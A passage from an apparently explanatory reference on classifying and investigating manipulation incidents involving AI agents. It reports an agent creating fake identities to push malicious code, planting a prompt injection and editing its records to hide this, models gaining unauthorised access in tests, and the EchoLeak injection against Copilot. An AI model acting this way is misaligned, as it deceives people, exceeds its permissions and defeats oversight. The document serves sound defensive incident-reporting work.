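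In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used these identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

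Nobody had deceived this agent. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its assigned task. The main event therefore doesn't belong on a scale for manipulated agents. If the maintainer is treated as the target, it would count as attempted manipulation, because the maintainer resisted. As a failure to keep an agent within its task, it went beyond an attempt, because the agent opened accounts and sent messages to real people. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of this broke its terms of service.

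Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, separate attacks on an AI system from harm that results from its misuse or malfunction. AISI's case belongs in the second category, as a malfunction. A manipulated purchasing agent fits both categories, because someone attacks it and it then does the damage. US agencies have since proposed the term "control incidents" for significant actions that neither an operator nor an attacker directed, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

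One part of the case does involve an attack on an agent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes a prompt injection that the Mythos 5 agent hid in a second project by the same developer, aimed at the developer's own AI coding agent. If the coding agent read the text and ignored it, that was an attempt. If it never read the text, the hidden instruction was only a hazard, because nothing tested the coding agent's resistance.

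The lack of harm is less reassuring because it depended on someone whom no procedure required to check the code. Approval by a maintainer is a planned barrier, but SC Media, citing Reuters, reports that the warning came from a student outside the project, who spotted the malicious code and told the maintainer. Two of the agent's fake accounts argued with the student, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

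The figures from this case are easy to misuse. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is not a failure rate for deployed agents, because AISI chose conditions that ordinary customers don't have. AISI also says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. An organisation could report one event, ten or nineteen from the same facts, so it needs to say what it is counting. The meaning of "incident" also varies. The public AI Incident Database lists the case as an incident while noting that nobody identified any real-world harm.

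### Do near misses predict accidents?

The usual argument for collecting near misses is that they warn of accidents. Much of this argument goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers have concluded from his ratio that the proportions stay roughly fixed, so that preventing small events prevents a predictable number of large ones. They have also concluded that small and large events have the same causes.

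The fixed ratio has not held up well. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), safety engineer Fred Manuele argued that nobody can check the figures because Heinrich's original files are unavailable, and that reducing frequent minor accidents does not reduce severe ones in proportion. A well-known example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers at a company that had been reassured by its falling injury rate. That rate mostly reflected everyday accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a tower full of fuel will overflow.

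The evidence for shared causes is better. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) argued that earlier researchers had confused this idea with the fixed ratio and so had tested it badly. They sorted the causes of events on British railways under 21 headings and compared events that involved injury or death, events that involved only damage, and near misses. For 18 of the 21 headings, the proportions did not differ significantly between the three groups, which they called qualified support. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the causes were the same, and railway accidents differ from manipulation in that no opponent is trying to cause them.

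For manipulated agents, a fixed ratio of near misses to losses is unlikely, because the ratio depends mostly on how well the barrier works. Suppose that fraudsters persuade purchasing agents to release 100 payments, and the bank's name check stops 95. That makes 19 near misses for every loss. If the bank improves its check to stop 99, there are 99 near misses for every loss, although the agents are as easy to fool as before. A company that saw its near misses rise from 95 to 99 might worry, even though it had become safer.

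The five payments that got through may also differ from the 95 that didn't. Perhaps the fraudsters behind the five had opened accounts in names that closely matched the supplier's. The near misses would then be a record of the clumsier frauds, and the deployer could study them without learning how it loses money. Van Steen and colleagues point out that cyber systems, unlike physical ones, face intelligent adversaries who adapt. Manipulators who were stopped by a barrier last year may have learned from that failure how to get around it.

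I think near misses are good evidence of weaknesses but poor evidence of how many losses to expect. The invented pump case shows that a stranger can get the agent to change an alarm limit, and the plant can fix that weakness without knowing how often it will happen. But Van Steen and colleagues report that organisations consistently struggle to turn early warnings into meaningful safety improvements.

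It is an open question whether manipulations that harm deployers have the same causes as those that barriers stop. Answering it would require enough cases of both kinds, with the tactic, the agent's actions and the barriers recorded the same way in each.

### Harm that comes to light later

"No harm found" means that investigators had found no harm by a particular date. Van Steen and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that organisations take an average of 181 days to discover a data breach, and they leave open when a late detection stops being a near miss. On the four-step scale, late detection does not by itself change how an event is classified. An event becomes a realised incident when harm occurs, even if everyone believes for six months that it was a near miss.

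The strength of a "no harm found" conclusion therefore depends on who looked and where. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, discusses whether the event was an incident or a hazard and notes that the news article describes no actual harm. The absence of harm in a news article is weaker evidence than a bank statement or an inspection of the pump, because the journalist may not have known about any harm.

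Even a large search can miss cases. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it discovered that the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, and it found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A count of these events made between January and August would have been wrong even if everyone had reported honestly.

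Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. The harm was the same under both explanations. A report should therefore record the cause and the step separately, so that either can be revised without changing the other.

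Suppose the manufacturer records a near miss at step 3 in March, and in April the purchasing agent pays a genuine invoice of €20,000 to the account that nobody had corrected. The manufacturer might then reclassify the March event as a realised incident, add the loss, and keep the earlier classification with its date and the reason for the change. It would not open an unrelated case in April, since the loss follows from the March manipulation. Events can also move down. If the supplier confirms that it really had changed banks and that its new finance lead sent the emails, there was no manipulation.

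How long to keep checking depends on the kind of harm. Calling the supplier on a number the company had before the emails can settle whether a payment arrived, but leaked data may surface years later or never. Reclassifying an event also requires that its records still exist. A legal commentary published by Mondaq suggests that organisations ask which of an agent's records would still be available after 90 days. If a company deleted everything at that point and took 181 days to discover a breach, the average IBM reports, it would have nothing left to examine.

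## What should a report say about the manipulation itself?

Investigators can compare near misses with losses only if deployers describe both in the same terms. Pustozerova and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026 and found no security reporting standard for AI agents. Deployers can borrow much from existing templates for AI incidents and for security incidents in general. But a manipulated agent is both the victim of a deception and the system that does the damage, and none of the templates adequately covers both roles.

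### What the published templates capture

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has a template for governments that want to make reporting mandatory. Dixon and Frase (2025) built it in *AI Incidents* from about a dozen AI databases and documents and seven reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The template's nine components are the type of event, the type of harm, the mechanism of harm, severity, technical information, context, the people and organisations involved, the response, and the ethical impact.

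The template suits near misses well. Dixon and Frase distinguish near misses from hazards, unlike the OECD. They would require organisations to report near misses but make reporting hazards voluntary. They also ask which safeguards existed before the event, so the pump manufacturer would have to list the payment limit that failed to stop the €48,000 payment.

This template has no obvious place for the fraudster. Dixon and Frase ask about "AI actors", meaning the provider, operator and deployer, and about the people the event affected. Their examples of non-technical causes include misuse and abuse by users, but the fraudster was not a user of the purchasing agent and only sent it emails. The technical information consists of standard documents about the system, the model and its training data. These would be the same for every event involving that system, so they can't explain why one particular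 email deceived the agent.

The OECD's form is meant for anyone reporting an AI incident, including members of the public. For *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date and the name of the AI system are optional, which is reasonable for a member of the public but too lax for a deployer reporting on its own agent.

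Several of the optional questions suit incidents involving agents. One is about the system's highest level of autonomy, which would distinguish an agent that releases payments from one that drafts them for a clerk. Others cover the business function, whether several AI systems interacted, and the steps to reproduce the incident.

However, a reporter could complete the OECD's form without mentioning that anyone lied. The options for how the AI system relates to the incident include direct cause, contributing factor, human error, and "overreliance and intentional misuse", but not deception of the system. The description could read "purchasing agent tried to pay the wrong account", which would be just as true of an agent that had confused two suppliers. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the OECD's introduction to the form, opens with a scam on a woman who thought she was in touch with Brad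 Pitt. Perset and colleagues accept that some reporters may need further guidance, for instance on causes that only people with privileged access can describe. A record of the manipulation could therefore supplement the form.

Security teams already have terms for deception in the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which comes from the American telecoms company Verizon. VERIS's *Threat Actions* divides what attackers and others do into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental.

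The social category fits the purchasing agent's case closely. One of its values is pretexting, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines in *action.social.variety.Pretexting* as "dialogue leveraging invented scenario", with a changed bank account as an example. The center's *action.social.variety.Evade Defenses* lists two related values: phishing, which always involves getting data from the victim, and forgery, which covers fake documents such as the board minutes that fooled the Wall Street Journal's shop agents. VERIS users can also mark an event as a near miss, which is one of four statuses in *vcdb-merged.json*, the schema file for version 1.3.6. The others are confirmed, suspected and false positive.

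Security specialists usually define a social attack by its human target. Verizon describes it as influencing human behaviour, and the *Social Engineering* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack patterns refers to the "manipulation and exploitation of people". An analyst might therefore classify an attack on an agent as hacking. But VERIS defines hacking as circumventing or thwarting logical security mechanisms, and the fraudster circumvented none, because the agent had permission to edit the record and release the payment. VERIS 1.3.6 lists SQL injection and several other kinds of injection under hacking, but not prompt injection.

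Two companies could therefore file identical frauds under different categories, and a researcher who counted only social attacks would miss one of them. A pretext fits better under the social category, with a note that the target was an AI agent. An injected command probably fits better under hacking, with the value "other" and a similar note.

VERIS also handles the order of events poorly, and a list of actions without their order would hide a build-up of small requests. In its notes on version 1.3.2, Verizon describes sequence as the main feature it is considering for a future version 2.0. Mouton (2016) describes the same gap in an academic model of social engineering. The model contained every component of an attack but not its flow over time, and this gap led to a second framework for the process.

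### A record for social manipulation

CSET's *AI Incident Collection* advises starting incident data collection with clear goals that support action. A field that would not change any decision only makes the form longer, so the record below pairs each field with a decision. The record is this reference's own proposal, although some fields come wholly or partly from the published schemes. "Both" means the field belongs in the short version for near misses and the full version for realised incidents.

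| Field | What to record | Origin | Decision it informs | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Where the messages arrived, and whether in an existing thread | VERIS; the thread is a proposal | Which channels may carry requests to the agent | Both |
| Claimed identity | Who the sender claimed to be | Proposal | Which identities to verify, and whom to warn about the impersonation | Both |
| Verified identity | Who the sender was and how anyone established it, or "unknown" | VERIS for the actor; the method is a proposal | Whether to block or report a particular person | Full |
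| Claimed authority | Why the sender was supposedly entitled to ask | Proposal | Which requests need a second approver | Both |
| Pretext | The false story, summarised by type | VERIS for the category; the story is a proposal | What to warn staff and other deployers about | Both |
| Tactic | One or more labels from a fixed list | Proposal | Which manipulations to test the agent against next | Both |
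| Turns and elapsed time | Number of messages, and the time from first message to first harmful action | VERIS for elapsed time; turns are a proposal | Whether monitoring has to cover whole conversations | Full |
| True details | Accurate facts that the sender used to gain trust | Proposal | Whether to look for a leak, and which facts to stop accepting as proof | Full |
| Doubt expressed | Any concern the agent voiced, and to whom | Proposal | Whether to route such concerns to a person | Full |
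| Exposing check | A check that would have revealed the lie, and why it did not | Proposal | Which check to add, enforce or repair | Both |
| Action | What the sender requested, what the agent attempted, and what took effect | Proposal | What to reverse, and which permission to narrow | Both |
| What stopped it | A planned barrier, an alert person or chance | Adapted from Dixon and Frase | Whether the deployer can rely on the same protection again | Both |
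| Actual harm | Type, amount, victims and any recovery | Dixon and Frase; Perset and colleagues | Whom to notify or compensate | Full |
| Credible worst case | The harm that would have followed without the barrier that worked | Proposal | How thoroughly to investigate | Both |
| Discovery | Who or what noticed, and when | VERIS for the time; the rest is a proposal | Where to look for events that nobody noticed | Both |

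Both versions also need the date, the organisation, the model and its version, the software around it, and where the event falls on the four-step scale. A near-miss report also needs the date of the last check for harm. The logs and the original messages belong in a separate evidence file.

The short version leaves out fields that require someone to read the whole conversation closely, make enquiries outside the company or add up losses. The person who handled the event can usually fill in the rest. Dixon and Frase favour practical categories over sophisticated ones because people are more likely to use them, and they suggest an abbreviated form for reports from the public. But the outcome of a near miss can be a poor guide to its importance. A deployer could require the full version for every near miss whose credible worst case passes a set threshold, for example a loss above €25,000 or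 any risk of injury.

### Fields that are easy to fill in badly

Verifying a sender's identity has to rely on something the sender doesn't control. The two Claude agents that checked with their owner's possibly stolen account might have entered "verified" with complete confidence. How the identity was checked is therefore as important as the result. In most frauds the honest entry will be "unknown", at least at first.

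Accounts of the same event may also conflict. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be no single truth about an incident involving people and agents. A clerk may remember cancelling a payment because the emails looked suspicious, while the bank's log shows a routine rejection. The record should name the source for any entry that depends on someone's judgement. VERIS has a confidence rating for the whole incident, from high to none. A deployer could use the same scale for single fields such as identity and pretext.

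A report may have no pretext to record even when manipulation occurred. MITRE's *Manipulate Human Behavior* points out that many social engineering techniques involve no outright deception. For instance, the researcher who used guilt to win concessions from an agent had a genuine complaint. The right entry in the pretext field for that case is "no false statement found", which is more informative than a blank.

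The action field has separate parts for what the sender requested, what the agent attempted and what it completed, because the request and the result can differ. An action counts as attempted once the agent makes the tool call and as completed once the call takes effect. For example, the agent that was asked to delete one message wiped its email setup but left the message on the provider's website. Under VERIS, analysts should record the result when it differs from what the attacker intended. That is sensible when there is space for only one of them, but in this case a deployer needs to know both that the agent did more damage than anyone asked for and that it failed at the task.

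Once investigators know that the sender lied, they can always think of a check that would have exposed the lie. The entry should therefore name one that the agent or an employee could have made with the information available at the time. It should also state whether the check did not exist, was skipped, or was carried out and failed. If nobody had a procedure for confirming new bank accounts, the company has to write one. If the agent skipped an existing procedure, a better one would not help, but the company could block the payment until the check is complete.

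Analysts can define the credible worst case as what would have happened if whatever stopped the action had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Without such a rule, cautious analysts will imagine a catastrophe every time. In the invented pump case from the last section, without the automatic trip the bearing would have failed at full speed and probably wrecked the pump. An explosion elsewhere in the plant would require a second failure that nobody has reason to expect, so it doesn't belong in the entry. Analysts may still disagree about how long a false account number would have gone unnoticed. Dixon and Frase list factors that bear on severity, including how long the harm lasts, how many people are exposed and whether anyone can undo the harm, but they leave a severity rating to later work.

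The doubt field should distinguish a concern the agent sent to a person from one that appears only in its reasoning trace. If the agent told an employee that the new account looked odd and the employee ignored it, the company has a staffing or training problem. If the concern stayed in the trace, software that scans for such remarks might have caught it. If nobody has looked at the trace, the entry should be "not checked", because "none" would mean someone looked and found no doubt.

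### The short version for the purchasing agent

This is how the pump manufacturer might complete the short version for its invented near miss.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Near miss, step 3. No harm found on the day the clerk cancelled the payment |
| Channel | Email to the agent's mailbox. Not yet known whether the sender wrote in an existing thread |
| Claimed identity | New finance lead at an existing supplier |
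| Claimed authority | Entitled to change where the supplier receives payment |
| Pretext | The supplier has a new bank account, and production will stop unless the manufacturer pays an invoice to it |
| Tactic | Claimed identity or authority; urgency; threat |
| Exposing check | A call to the supplier on the number already on file. Nobody made one, and no rule required it |
| Action | Requested: payment to a new account. Attempted: a change to the supplier's record and a €48,000 payment. Completed: the change to the record |
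| What stopped it | Payment: the bank's payee-name check held it, and a clerk cancelled it. Change to the record: nothing |
| Credible worst case | Loss of €48,000, plus any genuine invoices paid to the false account before someone noticed |
| Discovery | The bank's hold alerted the clerk |

The entry for the change to the record shows the manufacturer that it can restore the old account number that day. A report that said only "bank stopped fraudulent payment" would have left the false number in place. The form also lists the check that could have exposed the lie separately from the barrier that stopped the payment. The bank's check worked only because the names didn't match, while a call to the supplier could have exposed the lie even if they had.

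If the €48,000 had reached the fraudster, the manufacturer would complete the full version of the report. For turns and elapsed time, it would enter three emails from the sender over two days, plus any replies from the agent. It would list the order number as the true detail, and someone would need to find out whether that number came from the manufacturer, the supplier or a stolen document. Investigators would check the agent's messages and reasoning trace for any doubt. The sender's verified identity would probably remain "unknown". Under actual harm, the manufacturer would enter its loss, any money the bank later recovered, and whether the real supplier was still waiting for payment.

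### Would two people choose the same tactic?

The fixed list of tactics can follow the types described earlier: claimed identity or authority, urgency, small requests that grow, invented rules or documents, sympathy or guilt, false social proof, and messages relayed by another agent. FedPayments Improvement, a Federal Reserve site about payments, also lists offers that are too good to be true, and fear and threats, among the tactics scammers use on people. Adding "tempting offer", "threat", "other" and "unknown" makes eleven labels, and a record can have several.

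Analysts could easily apply these labels differently. The sender told the purchasing agent that production would stop unless the manufacturer paid. One analyst might reasonably label this as urgency and another as a threat. If the second analyst replaced the first in July, the company's figures would show urgency falling and threats rising, even though the fraudsters had changed nothing. The company might then focus its next round of testing on the wrong tactic.

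The way to find out is to have two people label the same set of events without seeing each other's answers. People who do this are called coders. Their percentage of matching answers is easy to calculate but flattering, because they would sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each coder assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

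Suppose two coders read 100 records and decide for each whether the sender used urgency.

| | Second coder: urgency | Second coder: no urgency |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: urgency | 40 | 10 |
| First coder: no urgency | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 records, so *pₒ* is 0.80. Each coder found urgency in half of the records. By chance, both would say "urgency" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and "no urgency" in another 25%, so *pₑ* is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

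The correction matters most for labels that apply to nearly every case or hardly any. Suppose both coders find a claimed identity in 90 of the 100 records, and again agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. The coders never agree on a single record that lacks a claimed identity. Kappa can also seem too low in such lopsided samples because a few disagreements change it a lot, so the counts are worth publishing next to it.

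Because one manipulation can involve several tactics, it is simplest to calculate kappa separately for each label. This also shows which definitions need work. A rule might define urgency as a deadline and a threat as a harmful consequence, and assign both labels to messages that contain both, such as the purchasing agent's emails. Coders should test a revised definition on new records, because they may remember their decisions on the old ones.

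How high kappa needs to be depends on how the data will be used. A kappa of 0.6 may be adequate for choosing which tactics to test an agent against, but it would be weak support for a claim that threats had risen from 20% to 25% of cases, since a difference that small could come from inconsistent coding. Neither AI template has established how well coders agree on its categories. Dixon and Frase present their list without an agreement test, and Perset and colleagues expect to test the OECD's form once the public can submit incidents through it.

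High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two coders may both pick urgency because the deadline is the most striking part of an email, even if the agent complied because of the claimed identity. The tactic field records what the sender did, and finding out what worked requires other evidence. Coders should also read the original messages. If they read only a summary that mentions a deadline, they will agree on urgency because the summary's writer already chose it.

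### Free text or fixed categories

Fixed categories are quick to fill in and easy to count. Perset and colleagues use yes-or-no questions and lists where they can because these make reports more consistent and easier to compare. Dixon and Frase add that inconsistent collection can leave data unusable. A fixed field also prompts the reporter to answer. If a written account doesn't mention that the agent had doubts, a reader can't tell whether it had none or the writer didn't check.

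Categories preserve only the distinctions someone thought of in advance. If a company files false identity and false authority under one label in 2026, it can't later use the labels to find out which of them its new agent resists. With a written account, someone could separate the cases. Similarly, if an analyst records a prompt injection under VERIS 1.3.6 by selecting "other" and writes nothing more, the case becomes nearly impossible to find again.

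Free text also has drawbacks. People have to read it before they can count anything, and writers vary in what they include. A careless summary may contain personal details or wording that another fraudster could reuse, which someone must remove before sharing it. Free text takes longer to write too, and a busy clerk faced with a large empty box may write only a few words.

Combining categories with a written description works better than using either alone. Dixon and Frase suggest recording the type of harm this way, with a short description. In VERIS, the summary should be written in ordinary language, with enough detail that someone could fill in most of the coded fields from it alone. That is a good standard for the manipulation record, because a second coder can then check the labels and a later analyst can apply new ones.

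Fixed categories work well for the channel, the tactic, the step on the scale, what stopped the action, and the type of harm. The pretext, the true details, and the check that exposed the manipulation vary too much for a useful list, so they fit better in free text. The reporter should probably write the summary before choosing the categories, so that the categories don't determine what it includes.

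The list of tactics will also need revision as manipulators change their methods. A growing share of "other" entries suggests the list is out of date. If many of those entries describe the same new tactic, the list's maintainers can add a label for it and give the list a new version number. They can then use the summaries to recode older cases, so that the tactic doesn't seem to have first appeared when its label was added.

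## What evidence must be kept to establish why the agent complied?

An analyst can fill in the tactic field of a manipulation record from the sender's messages alone, but can't determine from them why the agent complied. The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent might have released the €48,000 because the sender claimed to be the supplier's finance lead, because a recent update had made the model more compliant, or because the agent's instructions didn't cover how to confirm a new bank account. The three emails are consistent with all of these explanations, and each needs a different fix.

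### Where a cause can lie

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back past the pilot's last mistake through a chain of causes. The framework divides the causes of an agent's failure into three types. System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from task toask, including the training data, the feedback the model received, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent dealt with that situation. It can overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out its choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

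Applied to the purchasing agent, the framework produces a list of hypotheses to test.

| Kind of cause | Possible cause in this case | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The system prompt limits payments to approved suppliers but has no rule about new accounts | The system prompt in force that day |
| System factor | An update made the model more compliant | The developer's change log |
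| Contextual factor | The agent could both edit an account and pay into it | Its permissions at the time |
| Cognitive error, observation | It overlooked that the sender's address differed from the one on file | The full context, to see whether both addresses were in it |
| Cognitive error, understanding | It treated a genuine order number as proof of identity | Its replies and reasoning trace |
| Cognitive error, decision | It gave a threatened stoppage more weight than the risk of fraud | The reasoning trace, and tests with the threat removed |
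| Cognitive error, action | It planned to save the new account as a draft but overwrote the live one | The exact tool call and the database's response |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and different parties can often address them. For example, the developer controls the model's training, while the manufacturer can separate permission to edit accounts from permission to pay.

System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company tentatively attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. If a deployer's agent had become easier to persuade that week, the deployer could not have learned why by studying the fraudster's emails.

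### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues group the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs cover every input and output of the model and of the components around it, such as filters. Much of this material is too sensitive to circulate, so they separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators request it.

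| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts that bear on the event | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and harmless settings | Training and evaluation documents, change logs and, in serious cases, access to the model and scaffolding code |
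| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | The calls the agent made, the responses and errors, how it gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The manufacturer's report could therefore state that the agent was able to edit supplier records and pay up to €50,000. The emails, the clerk's name and the supplier's bank details would stay in storage. A copy of the database from before the edit also has a practical use, because it contains the account number that someone now has to restore.

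Most items of evidence are relevant to only one kind of cause. In the framework, system documentation is relevant to system factors, and tool details are relevant to contextual ones. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three kinds, so a deployer with little storage has good reason to keep those first.

A complete log can still be hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between low-level events and their meaning. If an agent uses a web browser, the log may show only the screen position of a click. An investigator needs to know that the click was on the "approve" button and which payment was displayed.

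### What EchoLeak left undetermined

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' email. They called it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after the researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public advisories and could only partly answer under each heading. Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious email or stop the data from leaving, but its design was not public. The email was clearly a contextual factor, but outsiders had no good description of which emails would trigger the failure. The model might have been unable to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it might have identified them as malicious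 and followed them anyway.

The last uncertainty affects the repair. If the model couldn't tell the commands apart, clearer labels on outside text might help. If it noticed and complied anyway, labels would do little, and the developer would have to change the model's training or block the action elsewhere. Without the missing information, outsiders also can't tell whether the patch removed the cause or only stopped emails like the researchers' own. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the logs, the reasoning traces, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

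### Evidence that shows how trust was abused

When someone has deceived an agent, investigators also need to know where the false information entered and how it came to look trustworthy. Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of such evidence with input from 23 experts in industry and universities. It emphasizes memory, delegation and communication between agents more than Ezell's framework does. The list is preliminary and leaves open which entries should be mandatory.

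The evidence would include a record of everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory. Suppose that in March a stranger tells the purchasing agent that a supplier has a new finance lead, and the agent saves this as a note. In May it reads the note and accepts an email from the supposed finance lead. The May log would show the agent relying on its own records, which looks reasonable, and only the March log would show that the note came from a stranger.

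The record also needs a version number or full copy of each document the agent read outside its memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, an investigator who followed the link to the false constitution would have found the current text, which might have differed from what the agent read when it agreed to the rules.

The list also separates the autonomy designers allowed from what the agent had in practice. A company may require a clerk to approve every new account, but if the clerk approves fifty at a time without reviewing them, the agent is effectively deciding alone. A report that described only the design would make it look as if the fraudster had fooled both the agent and a careful human. The company might then train its clerks to recognise fraud when the problem was that they weren't reviewing the accounts.

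A delegation chain shows who started a task and who passed it on. An outsider's request can gain authority as agents pass it along. Suppose a fraudster emails a sales agent, the sales agent asks the purchasing agent to settle an invoice, and the purchasing agent treats this as an internal instruction. The chain shows where the outsider's request turned into an internal one. The full text of the messages between the agents shows how that happened. For instance, the sales agent may have left out that the request came by email.

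Investigators also need to know which identity the agent used for each tool call, because an agent may act through its own account or use a user's permissions. If the purchasing agent logs in as a clerk, the supplier database will record that the clerk changed the account number, and the clerk may have to explain a change they didn't make. Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens, the keys that software uses to prove its identity. It is safer for deployers to log a reference to each token than the token itself, because anyone who found a working token in the log could use it to act as the agent.

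### Who holds the evidence?

The necessary records are usually spread over several organisations.

| Party | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| Developer | Model versions, change logs, training documents and, for models on its own servers, some inputs, outputs and reasoning traces |
| Deployer | The system prompt, permissions, approval rules, mailbox and agent memory |
| Tool provider | The requests it received, the identity behind them, and the results |
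| Affected party | Its losses, its own correspondence, and facts that expose the pretext |

In the purchasing agent's case, the real supplier can confirm whether it changed banks, which no log can establish. Who holds the evidence also depends on how the deployer obtained its agent. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may hold nearly all of it, whereas one that buys a finished service may never see a reasoning trace.

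Japan's AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) illustrates the resulting difficulty with a hypothetical case. A company's planning agent reads an outside report that contains a hidden instruction, and ships goods in the middle of the night. The developer insists that the model is normal, and the agent's provider calls the instruction an unexpected command. The company has too little information of its own to determine the cause, so it returns to human-operated systems. Both replies could be true, since a model can work as its developer intended and still obey a command that nobody foresaw. The institute wrote the case to argue for better monitoring, so it isn't evidence that such stalemates are common.

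A deployer has the most leverage over its vendor before signing a contract. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators to include incident response and audit capabilities in their cloud contracts, and recommends that vendors tell customers about any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A deployer could have such clauses specify which logs the vendor must keep, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over.

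### Records outside the agent's control

An agent's own account of what it did may be wrong, and agents can destroy or alter evidence, as the impersonation case in *Agents of Chaos* and the AISI case showed. Investigators therefore need some records that the agent cannot write or erase.

For the purchasing agent, the best of these are the bank's payment record and the supplier database's own audit log. The agent's log might show that it sent €48,000 but not that the bank held the payment. The database's log would show the old and new account numbers, the time of the change, and the login used to make it. If the agent had described its edit as a routine correction, this record would contradict that description.

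CISA and its partners come close to recommending independent records for industrial plants, but don't do so explicitly. They advise operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI an identity in the logs that is clearly distinct from human users and ordinary machines. They also want staff to check its output against other sources, such as temperature and vibration sensors. If the agent cannot overwrite those readings, investigators can also use them to correct its account of an incident afterwards.

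In the invented pump case, the plant could establish the sequence of events from the control system, the vibration sensor and the trip, even without the agent's log. But none of these recorded the false service engineer, so the plant needs the conversation to explain why the limit changed, as well as the equipment records to confirm the change.

When records from several systems are combined, differences between the systems' clocks can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the database's clock runs ten seconds behind the mail server's. An edit that the agent made four seconds after reading an email would appear to have happened six seconds before, and an investigator might rule out the email as the cause. A shared identifier for each task, attached to every message and tool call, helps restore the order. Without one, someone has to measure how far the clocks differ.

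### Preserving the evidence

Steps taken in the first hours after an incident is discovered can destroy the best evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project hosted by the standards organisation OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. To contain an incident involving a model with memory, the framework suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Those steps would stop a planted note from doing further harm but would also delete it. The framework therefore calls for forensic copies before containment and for a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled each copy. A deployer in a hurry could first suspend the agent's permission to make payments, which stops the immediate danger and leaves the memory untouched, and then make the copies.

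Pustozerova and colleagues want deployers to store the agent's full context in a form that resists tampering, because manipulated text may be in the context only briefly. A chain of hashes can make tampering visible. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the deployer sends a copy of the latest hash to a separate system on Tuesday. Someone who later rewrites Monday's entry would have to recompute every hash after it, and the new hashes would no longer match the saved copy.

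A hash chain can reveal that someone altered an entry, but not that an entry was false when the agent wrote it or that an event was never logged. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a reporting scheme works could design attacks that never appear in it. Records from other systems partly address this, since an attacker would have to avoid leaving traces in those too.

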